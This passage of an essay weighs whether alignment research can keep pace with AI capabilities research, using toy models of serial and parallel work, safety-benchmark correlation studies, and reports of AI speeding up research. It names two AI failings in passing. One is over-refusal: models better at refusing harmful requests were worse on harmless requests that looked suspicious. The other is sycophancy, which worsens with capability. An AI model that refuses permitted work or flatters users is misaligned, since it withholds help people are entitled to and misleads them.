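A research result usually helps the two fields by different amounts. Suppose that, in the running example, a new result contributes 10 units to alignment and 30 to capabilities. The result saves alignment more time, even though capabilities research gains three times as many units, because alignment research is much slower. Alignment completes 10 units a year, so it saves a full year, while capabilities research completes 110 units a year and saves only 0.27 years. Alignment is then ready in 9 years and the danger date is about 8.8 years away, so alignment is about 0.2 years late instead of 0.9.

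In general, a result worth a units to alignment and c units to capabilities saves alignment a/v_A years and capabilities c/v_C years. Alignment's lateness falls if a/v_A is larger than c/v_C. People should therefore compare years saved rather than units gained. In this example, 10 units for alignment save as much time as 110 for capabilities.

Now suppose the result is still worth 10 units to alignment but 150 to capabilities. Alignment researchers know as much as they did in the first case and are ready on the same date, but capabilities research saves almost 1.4 years, so alignment is now about 1.3 years late. The result worsens alignment's position here, although it improved it in the first case with the same absolute progress in alignment.

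If all these numbers were certain, neither result would change the outcome, because alignment would still be late. A second result like the first would put it half a year ahead. If the lateness is uncertain, with a standard deviation of five years, even one result changes alignment's chance of coming first. That chance is 43% with neither result, 49% with the one worth 30 units to capabilities, and 40% with the one worth 150.

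Helping both fields equally can mean different things. If each field gains 10 units, alignment saves a year and capabilities research saves about a month. If each saves a year, alignment is still 0.9 years late. If each becomes 50% faster, as with the hypothetical method that cut a twelve-month project to eight months, alignment saves 3.3 years and capabilities research saves 3.0.

Alignment saves more time from the 50% speed-up only because it had more time left to save, and it is still 0.6 years late, so those last two numbers are not evidence that the speed-up helps alignment win. The years saved are a good guide to how the odds will change after a one-off result, but for a lasting change in speed, the forecaster has to check whether the ratio v_A/v_C has risen. A uniform speed-up reduces the expected lateness and the uncertainty about it in the same proportion, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

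### Can anyone measure the units?

Alignment and capabilities work do not have to be measured in comparable units. If researchers counted alignment in units half the size, 200 units would remain and they would complete 20 a year. Relative speed would double from 0.09 to 0.18, but the relative speed alignment needed would also double, from 0.1 to 0.2, and alignment would still be ready in ten years. Relative speed therefore cannot be interpreted without an estimate of how much work is left, and the estimates that matter are all in years.

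Separating the two kinds of progress is harder. The 2019 interview followed one with Pushmeet Kohli, a safety researcher at DeepMind. In Wiblin's summary, Kohli thinks the line between safety and other AI research is blurry, and that people who want AI to go well need not be fussy about which side they work on. Christiano agreed that getting AI to do what people want is closely tied to making it more capable. But he still distinguished work that mainly changes when things become possible from work that changes how AI development turns out. He thought alignment researchers should choose problems that companies would not have to solve anyway to make a useful product.

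Benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, can measure the two separately only if safety benchmarks measure something other than capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do. They gave several dozen language models a capabilities score that combined each model's results on tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely the ranking by that score matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. Capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, where 100% would mean identical rankings.

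Scores on several supposed safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises common moral judgements, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats popular misconceptions. A company could improve its scores on these tests just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such improvements as safety progress "safetywashing". Anyone who estimated v_A from rising scores on these benchmarks would be counting capabilities progress as alignment progress.

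Other benchmarks gave the opposite result. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back to them, the correlation with capability was −66.8%, so more capable models generally behaved worse. The paper suggests that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how a model tends to behave may not, but it warns against relying on that distinction without checking each test.

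The models in that study are now old, but later work has found similar problems with newer ones. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. For example, BBQ, a widely used bias test, includes questions such as which of two people is strong, when the text says only that they go to the gym together. A model may fail to answer that it can't tell because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

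The clearest separation was in refusals. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked suspicious, and neither skill was simply a form of general capability. But safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. Desai and colleagues note that the reason may be that safety has many parts, not that the tests are bad. Either way, these differences make it hard to defend using a single number for alignment progress.

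Tests of AI agents have the same problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. After adjusting for general knowledge, it found no link between the safety scores and how well the models completed ordinary agent tasks. This is some evidence that the benchmarks measure something besides capability, although with only 18 models the study could easily have missed a moderate link. In an earlier sample of seven models, there seemed to be a strong trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks, but it disappeared when the sample grew to 18.

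A model's safety score can also be a misleading measure of how much alignment researchers know. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 is capable enough to help design a weapon. Alignment researchers knew far more when GPT-5 came out, but they also had a much more capable system to make safe. Safety scores can therefore fall even while alignment research makes rapid absolute progress.

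The most promising way to separate the two effects is to test one model with and without a technique. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy). The Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, so it was nearly useless for comparing their calibration. But it may work well for comparing calibration techniques on a single model. A similar experiment could show how much a new alignment technique improves a model's behaviour and how much it improves general performance.

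Researchers would still have to convert those improvements into years, which no benchmark does. This means estimating when each field would have reached the same point without the technique, including the chance that somebody else would soon have discovered it. The estimates can be rough if the difference is large. In the running example, the first result saves alignment a year and capabilities research 0.27 years. The result would still improve alignment's position if the true saving for capabilities were three times the estimate, but would worsen it if the saving were four times the estimate.

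## The argument that alignment needs years money cannot buy

Comparing the years that a result saves each field works well if all research is parallel. If alignment also contains serial work, a result that helps only with the parallel part may save no time. Yudkowsky and Soares both think alignment contains a lot of serial work. On their view, delaying AI is very valuable, even if it leaves alignment researchers with less money or slows some of their work.

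The argument has four premises:

1. Alignment contains serial work.
2. Capabilities research contains less of it.
3. The serial work, rather than the parallel work, determines when alignment will be ready.
4. More money and more people cannot shorten the serial work.

If all four premises are true, extra funding cannot bring forward T_A, the date when alignment is ready. Delaying T_C, the danger date, is then the main way to improve alignment's chances. But someone could accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion, because the parallel work might take longer than the serial work, or because capabilities research might be just as serial.

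### Yudkowsky on economic growth

Yudkowsky (2013) gave an early version of the argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* He thought the future depended mostly on whether friendly AI (FAI), meaning AI whose goals are good for people, came before unfriendly AI. He thought the most likely cause of failure was "serial research depth", the number of steps researchers would have to take one after another. Researchers working on friendly AI needed a theory of how an AI could keep improving itself without losing its original goals, which seemed to him to depend on mathematics and insight. He thought people building unfriendly AI could more easily combine many separate pieces of work and make more use of raw computing power.

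Economic growth pays for more researchers in both fields, which would favour unfriendly AI because work on it can be split among more people. Yudkowsky therefore preferred a world in which unfriendly AI would arrive in 2055 to one in which it would arrive in 2035. He agreed that a richer world would spend more on alignment, but said it would also spend more on the rest of AI. He wanted to know whether a well-meaning person should take or avoid opportunities to speed up growth. He was not proposing to slow the world economy, which he thought would achieve little and could be risky.

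### Soares's toy model

In 2022 Soares applied the idea to research that advances both alignment and capabilities. He had often heard people defend such research by saying it advanced alignment more than capabilities. He thought most of it did more harm than good, and used an invented example to explain why.

Suppose it takes 1,000 person-years to align AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Of these, 900 divide into five-year chunks, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks a more realistic picture is 1,800 people taking ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of them faster. People can work on all four at the same time, but alignment still takes at least 25 years.

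If AGI is 26 years away, alignment can be ready with a year to spare. But if a project completes all 900 years of parallel work immediately and also brings AGI forward by two years, AGI arrives in 24 years, when each of the long chunks still has a year to go. Soares calls the loss of those two years "a death sentence". Judged by units of work, the project would look very good, because it completed nine-tenths of alignment and shortened the time to AGI by only a thirteenth.

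Losing the two years is fatal only because the race is so close, and it is less decisive when the date of AGI is uncertain. If a forecaster expects AGI in 26 years, with a standard deviation of five years, alignment has about a 58% chance of being ready in time. Losing two years reduces that to 42%, which is still a terrible trade for parallel work that alignment researchers would have finished anyway.

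Whether they would have finished it depends on how many there are. One person can complete five of the short chunks in 25 years, so 36 people can complete all 180. With four more people on the long chunks, 40 perfect researchers would be ready in 25 years, and even 40 million would need that long. But the people in Soares's more realistic version do only a twentieth as much useful work, so it would take 720 of them to complete the short chunks.

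There were about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025. At Soares's discount, they would need 30 years for the parallel work, which would make it the bottleneck. Alignment would be four years late without the project and one year late with it, which makes the trade look much better. The parallel work would soon stop being the bottleneck, because one year of growth at the field's recent rate would take the field past 720 people. Soares invented the figures to illustrate a point and says his real view is more complicated. Even so, the third premise depends on the size and quality of the field as well as the nature of the problem.

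### The serial floor

A serial floor is the shortest calendar time in which people can solve a research problem, however many of them work on it. Let F be the serial floor in years, P the parallel work in person-years and N the number of people doing the parallel work. If researchers finish the serial work before they start the parallel work, the total time is

T = F + P/N.

Hiring reduces P/N towards zero but leaves F unchanged. This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who made the point about computers with several processors in 1967. If 5% of a program's running time is serial, adding processors can make the program at most 20 times as fast.

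The table uses Soares's figures (F = 25 and P = 900) but assumes that people can divide the parallel work as finely as they like.

| People on the parallel work | Time until alignment is ready | Time saved by adding one person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 years | 8.2 years |
| 36 | 50 years | 8 months |
| 180 | 30 years | 10 days |
| 1,800 | 25.5 years | 2.4 hours |

If the two kinds of work happen at the same time, as in Soares's example, the total is the larger of F and P/N. Hiring then shortens the total up to 36 people and has no effect beyond that.

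The formula also shows whether a delay to AGI is worth a cut in alignment funding. Halving the field adds P/N years to the parallel work, so the delay has to be longer than that to be worthwhile. Suppose a one-year delay would also halve the number of alignment researchers, perhaps because the field's donors hold their wealth in AI companies. If 1,800 people were doing the parallel work, halving them would make it take a year instead of six months. Alignment would be ready six months later and AGI would arrive a year later, a net gain of six months. If only 180 people were doing it, the work would take ten years instead of five, a net loss of four years. The argument for accepting less funding in exchange for time is therefore much stronger for a large field than for a small one.

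Economists usually model research with a different formula, in which returns to hiring diminish but never reach zero. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that, at any given level of technology, the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power of three-quarters. Sixteen times as many researchers would then work eight times as fast, and enough researchers could reach any speed. The paper also raises a possibility it credits to the economist Phil Trammell, that a fast-growing population of researchers might do the most easily divided tasks first, leaving tasks that are increasingly hard to divide. If alignment is like this, serial work could be a minor problem today and become the bottleneck after a hiring boom.

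Trammell (2026) has since developed the idea himself in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. His example is a team of engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they cannot do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. But Trammell thinks this limit could be loosened. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for example, the engineers could test many changes at once. He calls such tools and methods "parallelization technology".

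This weakens the fourth premise, because money could lower the serial floor indirectly by paying for better tools. But alignment theory has no obvious equivalent of the simulator. A simulator helps engineers who already know what they want to test, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment researchers still lack the right concepts.

### Researchers who do not "stack"

Soares has also argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". He means that people with their own ideas about how to solve alignment mostly pursue them separately, so adding more such people increases the number of attempts but doesn't speed up any of them.

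A commenter with experience of academia did not find this surprising. To make each other more productive, two competent researchers interested in the same topic also need a similar way of thinking about it and good personal chemistry. The commenter put the odds of such a match at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. Ten researchers form 45 possible pairs, so the chance of at least one match among them would be between 4% and 20%.

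However, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, which at the same odds would include roughly 5 to 25 good matches. The failure to stack could therefore be partly due to the field's small size, as long as suitable partners can find each other in a larger one.

Hiring more researchers could save time even if none of them sped up another's work. Suppose an attempt to solve a theoretical problem takes 25 years on average, with a standard deviation of five years, and attempts are independent. The fastest of ten attempts would take about 17 years on average. This can't happen in Soares's toy model, because every long chunk of work takes at least 25 years.

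Which assumption is better depends on why theoretical work is slow. A larger group will probably find the right idea sooner if most people start with the wrong one, but not if every route to a solution passes through the same slow steps. Other researchers must also be able to recognise the right answer when somebody finds it, which may be difficult if they each think about the problem differently.

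The same commenter suggested funding a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, on the assumption that 1% of them would succeed. With a hundred independent teams, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. The person who started the discussion liked the plan but said it did not answer the original question of how to make serial work parallel. The plan runs many serial projects at once without dividing any of them.

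### Which alignment work is serial?

Soares sorts alignment research by how much it depends on theory. His clearest example of parallel work is studying an artificial mind that already exists. With good tools for looking inside it, many researchers could examine it at once and combine their findings. Developing a theory of minds, or finding the right concepts for thinking about them, is at the serial end. He compares this to Einstein's theory of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required somebody to withdraw for several years and rethink the basic concepts. He places much current alignment research in between.

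The work may sometimes take longer than one person's career. Soares thinks that technical fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, and that the next generation learns enough from those concepts to understand the problem while still being young enough to find a new approach. If alignment has to go through this process three times, a crash programme in the last five years before AGI would probably fail, however large it was. He considers even the 25 years in his toy model optimistic. But all his examples involve human researchers, and he was writing before AI agents could carry out research projects.

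Several commenters on Soares's argument questioned this way of sorting research. One pointed out that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, also has serial parts. Researchers had to learn how to interpret transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, before many people could apply the methods. A single project can therefore contain both kinds of work.

Another commenter noticed that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering work can usually be split among many people. Technology advances quickly in wartime, for example, when governments put large numbers of engineers to work. Somebody replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once researchers work that out, a huge number of engineers could help build the solution.

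The reply is convincing only if alignment research needs a theory before it can make much practical progress. Developers who hope for alignment escape velocity expect to make progress without one. If they are right, they could skip or postpone much of the work that Soares considers serial.

A more practical objection is that nobody knows in advance which work is serial. Funders who want to favour serial work may need the results of parallel work to identify it. For example, a thousand cheap experiments might reveal which theoretical question matters. Those experiments would then be the first step in the serial chain, and hiring more people to run them would get alignment done sooner. This is a good reason for funders not to neglect parallel work. It weakens the case for delay less, because an extra year can be used for both kinds of work even if nobody can tell them apart.

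### Christiano's objection to a long chain of claims

When Yudkowsky published his argument in 2013, Christiano objected that it required a whole series of claims to be true:

- The future depends mainly on whether friendly or unfriendly AI comes first.
- This will happen quite soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
- The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable.
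- The main difficulty of that theory, compared with work on unfriendly AI, is its serial depth.
- A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how parallel AI research is.

Christiano thought that none of these five claims deserved a probability above one half. If they were independent and each had a probability of exactly one half, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%, and he put it below 1%. Even if all five were true, he guessed that a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only 0.002% worse. Multiplying the 1% and 0.002% figures gave him an expected loss of 0.00002%. He expected other effects of growth, such as a lower risk of war, to matter far more.

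Yudkowsky answered that almost anything looks improbable if someone breaks it into enough steps. A sceptic could have made the Moon landing look impossible by listing everything it supposedly required. Some items on the list would have been unnecessary, and the list would have left out other ways of reaching the same result. A commenter who later looked up the psychology found that people's estimates do change when a question is broken into parts. For example, they think death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" is more likely than death from natural causes. But the commenter pointed out that this does not show which way of asking gives the better answer.

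Yudkowsky also gave odds, but he considered the second claim irrelevant and treated the third and fourth as one. He put the first at 5:1 or 10:1, the combined claim at between 2:1 and 4:1, and the last at 10:1 or better. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives roughly 50–66%, at least fifty times Christiano's figure.

That large disagreement matters less than it seems. Even with Yudkowsky's probability and Christiano's estimate of the harm, a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only about 0.001% worse. Yudkowsky was mainly asking whether the effect was good or bad, while Christiano was mainly asking whether it was large enough to care about.

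The objection is also weaker against Soares. He was writing about research that advances AI directly, so he did not need the claim that general economic growth noticeably affects AI research. Christiano had doubted that claim partly because little of the relevant AI work seemed to be under way in 2013, so a million extra workers who arrived that year and left the next might not have made AI research any more parallel. This reason is much weaker in 2026, when companies spend billions of dollars a year on AI research.

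Christiano also doubted that alignment research is harder to do in parallel than capabilities research. He imagined someone arguing that a dam is safe only if its builders understand the theory first, and that hiring more people makes this less likely because somebody might stumble on a way to build the dam without the theory. He found this argument ridiculous. He also listed other ways AI might turn out well or badly. There might be one safe approach and one dangerous one, and people might choose between them more or less at random. Or there might be many approaches, and people might have to work out in advance which were safe. Christiano said that the argument about parallel work would not apply to most of these cases, and that more parallel work would help in some.

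Yudkowsky replied only that the case for alignment being the more serial field was better than the case for the reverse, and that this was enough to decide which way growth pushed the odds. That may be true, but anyone who wants to give up alignment funding in exchange for a delay also has to know how much more serial alignment is, which he did not say in his reply.

### Ways to shorten serial work

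Katja Grace, who studies forecasts of AI progress, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth should make research less parallel. If the economy grows faster than the population, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several people, without a newcomer having to learn the subject from scratch. Self-driving cars, for instance, would give researchers more time each day to think. She concluded that growth was more like slowing down time than speeding it up.

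Whether Grace is right depends on how growth affects research. In Soares's example, alignment needs 25 serial years and AGI is 26 years away. Suppose growth lets every researcher do 10% more work a year. The serial work then takes 22.7 years and AGI arrives in 23.6, so alignment is still ready in time. Now suppose growth instead funds 10% more researchers, and capabilities research is entirely parallel. AGI still arrives in 23.6 years, but the serial work takes the full 25, so alignment is 1.4 years late. Real growth probably does some of both. Grace acknowledged that growth could be harmful if it speeds up other activities but not people's ability to think and prepare, though she did not find that obvious.

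Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that growth leaves people less time to think before important decisions, which contradicts Grace's view. He expected a faster-growing world to reach any given level of scientific development after relatively less serial work, but Grace thinks each researcher will have had more time to think by then.

The conflict is clearest if alignment has to wait for a new generation of researchers. Christiano counted it as a benefit that economic growth does not make people age faster. Here it would be a disadvantage, because growth speeds up capabilities research but does not make young researchers grow up any sooner.

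Money can also buy time for individual researchers. One suggestion, from the discussion of how to make serial work parallel, was to hire people to cook for theorists, mow their lawns and find experts to answer their questions. Suppose this help let a theorist spend 40 hours a week on a problem instead of 25. A chunk of work that would have taken 25 years would then take less than 16, if progress depends only on hours worked. The saving would be smaller if ideas need time to mature, or if the theorist cannot think productively for 40 hours a week.

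Institutions can help too. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that science already has ways to make serial work parallel, such as peer review, and that these have let mathematicians explore new areas quickly. Adding people to alignment might therefore help almost as much as it would if the work divided perfectly. The argument is plausible for large problems that researchers can split into parts, because a mathematician can build on a colleague's theorem without rediscovering it. It is less plausible for the work that most concerns Soares, because nobody yet knows what the parts are.

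### A serial floor for capabilities

The second premise compares two fields, so evidence that alignment research is serial is not enough to show that the premise is true. Capabilities research could also have a serial floor. Let F_A be the floor for alignment and F_C the floor for capabilities. If both fields could hire without limit, alignment would be ready after F_A years and AGI would arrive after F_C years, so alignment would come first exactly when F_A is smaller than F_C.

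Even when hiring is limited, a large floor for capabilities changes the effect of extra money. Suppose alignment needs 25 years of serial work followed by 5 years of parallel work with its current staff, and AGI is 32 years away, so alignment finishes two years early. If both fields double their staff, alignment will be ready in 27.5 years. The table shows two possibilities for capabilities.

| Capabilities work at present staffing | Danger date after both fields double | Alignment's position |
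|---|---|---|
| 2 years serial, 30 years parallel | 17 years | 10.5 years late |
| 28 years serial, 4 years parallel | 30 years | 2.5 years early |

The chip industry is probably closer to the second case. Christiano thought it would struggle to absorb twice the investment, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought serial work limited progress in chips more clearly than in alignment. Alignment research was small and could still make good use of new funding. This is a strong objection to the claim that general economic growth favours capabilities, at least for the part of AI progress that depends on better chips.

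Other parts of AI research have serial steps too. Trammell points out that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. A company with more chips can run more experiments at the same time, but it needs faster chips or some other technical advance to shorten each one. It cannot avoid these waits by trying every possible model at once, because a model with 10 trillion settings would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions even if each setting could take only two values. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating work, which limits how many of them can be useful at once.

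Soares's verdict on projects that help both alignment and capabilities also depends on whether capabilities research has a serial bottleneck of its own. If serial work determines when both AGI and alignment are ready, a project that completes only parallel work in both fields speeds up neither. Such a project, which Soares considers fatal, would then be merely useless. One reader asked Soares whether he had a similar model for building AGI, but suspected he thinks AGI needs little or no further serial work.

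AGI may need less time that money cannot buy than alignment does, because developers may be able to build a system without understanding it. Another commenter expected people to build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of, unless the theory of alignment advanced first. The commenter gave the example of a genetic algorithm, a program that creates many candidate solutions, keeps the best and varies them again. Its designers can get a working result without knowing why it works. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment researchers cannot rely on trial and error in this way, because they need to know how the system will behave in situations they cannot safely test.

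Trial and error still takes calendar time, since each round has to finish before developers can use its results in the next. If a round takes six months and ten rounds remain before AGI, capabilities research needs at least five years of serial time. If fifty rounds remain, it needs at least 25 years, the same as alignment in Soares's example.

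## Evidence on whether research time can be compressed

Economists have long tried to measure how much faster research goes when more people do it. In Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, the speed of research is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, λ. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is less than 1, doubling the number raises the speed by less than that because the newcomers partly repeat what others are already doing, which economists call "stepping on toes". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that λ is three-quarters.

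Estimates of λ vary widely. Samuel Kortum reported in 1993 that studies of how patents respond to research spending put it between 0.1 and 0.6. Patents are a rough measure of knowledge, and a company's own patents don't measure how much its work helped other companies, so λ for a whole field could be higher.

| λ | Effect of doubling the number of researchers | Researchers needed to double the speed |
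|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% faster | About 1,000 times as many |
| 0.6 | 52% faster | 3.2 times as many |
| 0.75 | 68% faster | 2.5 times as many |

This model has no serial floor, but that makes little practical difference at the bottom of the range, because nobody can hire a thousand times as many alignment researchers.

Yudkowsky's claim that alignment is the more serial field amounts to a claim that it has a lower λ. Suppose λ is 0.4 for alignment and 0.6 for capabilities. If both fields double in size, alignment research goes 32% faster and capabilities research 52% faster, so alignment's relative speed falls by 13%. If the values are swapped, it rises by 15%. The economic evidence shows that hiring has diminishing returns, but there seems to be no estimate of λ for either field, so it doesn't show which field they affect more.

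Large fields may also be slower to take up new ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among about 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and found that when a subject publishes more papers a year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already highly cited. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who cannot keep up rely on work that everybody knows, which makes it harder for new ideas to get attention.

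Citations measure attention, and a field can progress while still citing its classics. AI capabilities have improved quickly even though AI researchers publish far more than 10,000 papers a year. If a field's size does slow its research, it should slow capabilities more than alignment, which had only about 600 technical researchers in 2025. Alignment could therefore grow a great deal before its size became an obstacle.

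### What a crash programme could and could not speed up

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, is a popular example of spending money to save time. The US Army took charge in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, most of whom built or ran its factories.

The Manhattan Project's leaders saved time by pursuing several methods at once. They built plants in Tennessee for three different ways of enriching uranium, and reactors in Washington State to make plutonium, while physicists at Los Alamos designed bombs around materials that hardly existed yet. This was expensive because some of the work was bound to be unnecessary, but nobody had to wait to find out which method would succeed.

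The plutonium work still had to go through several steps in order. A team in Chicago got the first reactor working in December 1942. A larger pilot reactor followed in November 1943, and the first full-size one in September 1944. When Los Alamos received plutonium from the pilot reactor in the spring of 1944, its physicists took measurements showing that the material would set off their planned bomb too early, and they had to switch designs. A larger team of designers could not have made those measurements sooner, because the samples did not exist.

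The Manhattan Project was also mostly engineering. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by 1942 they knew roughly what a bomb required. A crash programme for alignment could work the same way once researchers knew what a solution would involve. Soares doubts that they do, and the project is weak evidence about how quickly money could help them find out.

### Old theoretical problems that AI has solved

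AI labour could shorten serial work even if extra people cannot. An AI researcher that thinks at human speed could work 168 hours a week instead of 40. If progress depended only on hours worked, it would finish one of the 25-year chunks in Soares's toy model in about six years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that developers can also use extra computing power to let each AI researcher reason for longer, rather than to run more of them. The paper predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

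Theoretical computer science has since provided examples. In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 25 years old. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list can be true together, where each condition involves three yes-or-no variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a faster method. An internal Claude model found the core of that method on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI released a separate refutation on October 26, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

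In November both companies released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. The permanent is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have Lean versions.

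The release dates don't show how long the models worked on these problems, but the time spent on a smaller result is clearer. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate standard for digital signatures and had survived two years of expert review.

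These results are evidence against the general claim that hard theory takes generations of human work. The time a problem has been open is evidently a poor guide to how much longer it must take. VP ≠ VNP had been open for nearly fifty years, and in 2025 someone could easily have concluded that it would take another generation of mathematicians.

Soares can still defend a narrower claim, because neither result tests whether AI can shorten the stage he is most worried about, when researchers have slightly wrong concepts and do not yet know what to prove. Both problems already had precise statements, so it was clear what would count as a proof, and people had spent decades developing the definitions and partial results. But the results do suggest that once alignment researchers can state a problem precisely, the remaining theoretical work might take weeks rather than decades.

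### Research without a known target

Two experiments from 2026 tested AI agents on less well-defined problems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed from what it was built for. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors, who had worked on the questions for months, graded the results as they would a conference submission.

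They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, which was a surprise, since nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted likely failures beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' own first ideas, but they tested these on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in much the same way.

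Extra time would probably not have helped much, because the agents did not use the time they had. In the personas experiment, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for running the model. They worked fast enough to do months of research in a week, but they lacked the judgment to notice that an idea deserved a better test.

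The other experiment used a problem with a numerical score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training technique. Each model received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Epoch compared their results with those of a technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper the models had never seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that technique's gain, but its method slowed training. Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and removing out-of-scope gains. Claude Fable 5 produced no useful improvement.

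Epoch also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper during training, but none matched the original. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments.

Two papers and one training technique are a small sample, and some of the models are already out of date. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. But the experiments point to a plausible remaining bottleneck, which is that models can now do long sequences of work quickly but still have trouble deciding which ones are worth completing.

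### AI in everyday capabilities research

Companies' own records are similarly mixed. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the increase may have come from researchers delegating different tasks.

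People still came up with most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, one of them said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. One researcher told the company he had no confidence that people would remain better than AI at generating ideas for long.

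METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much AI had sped up research across a whole company. It examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times, and METR attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On that estimate, AI alone made capabilities research about 1.7 times as fast.

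Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The index may also exaggerate real progress because its tasks are easy to verify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting acceleration, but he finds that reading untenable once the unreleased models are included.

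In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated a much larger effect on their own work, with the latest model letting them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and pointed out that faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. If half of the work were done 12 times as fast and the other half did not speed up, the company would be about 1.8 times as fast. The half that did not speed up might include waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next.

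### Models that do alignment research

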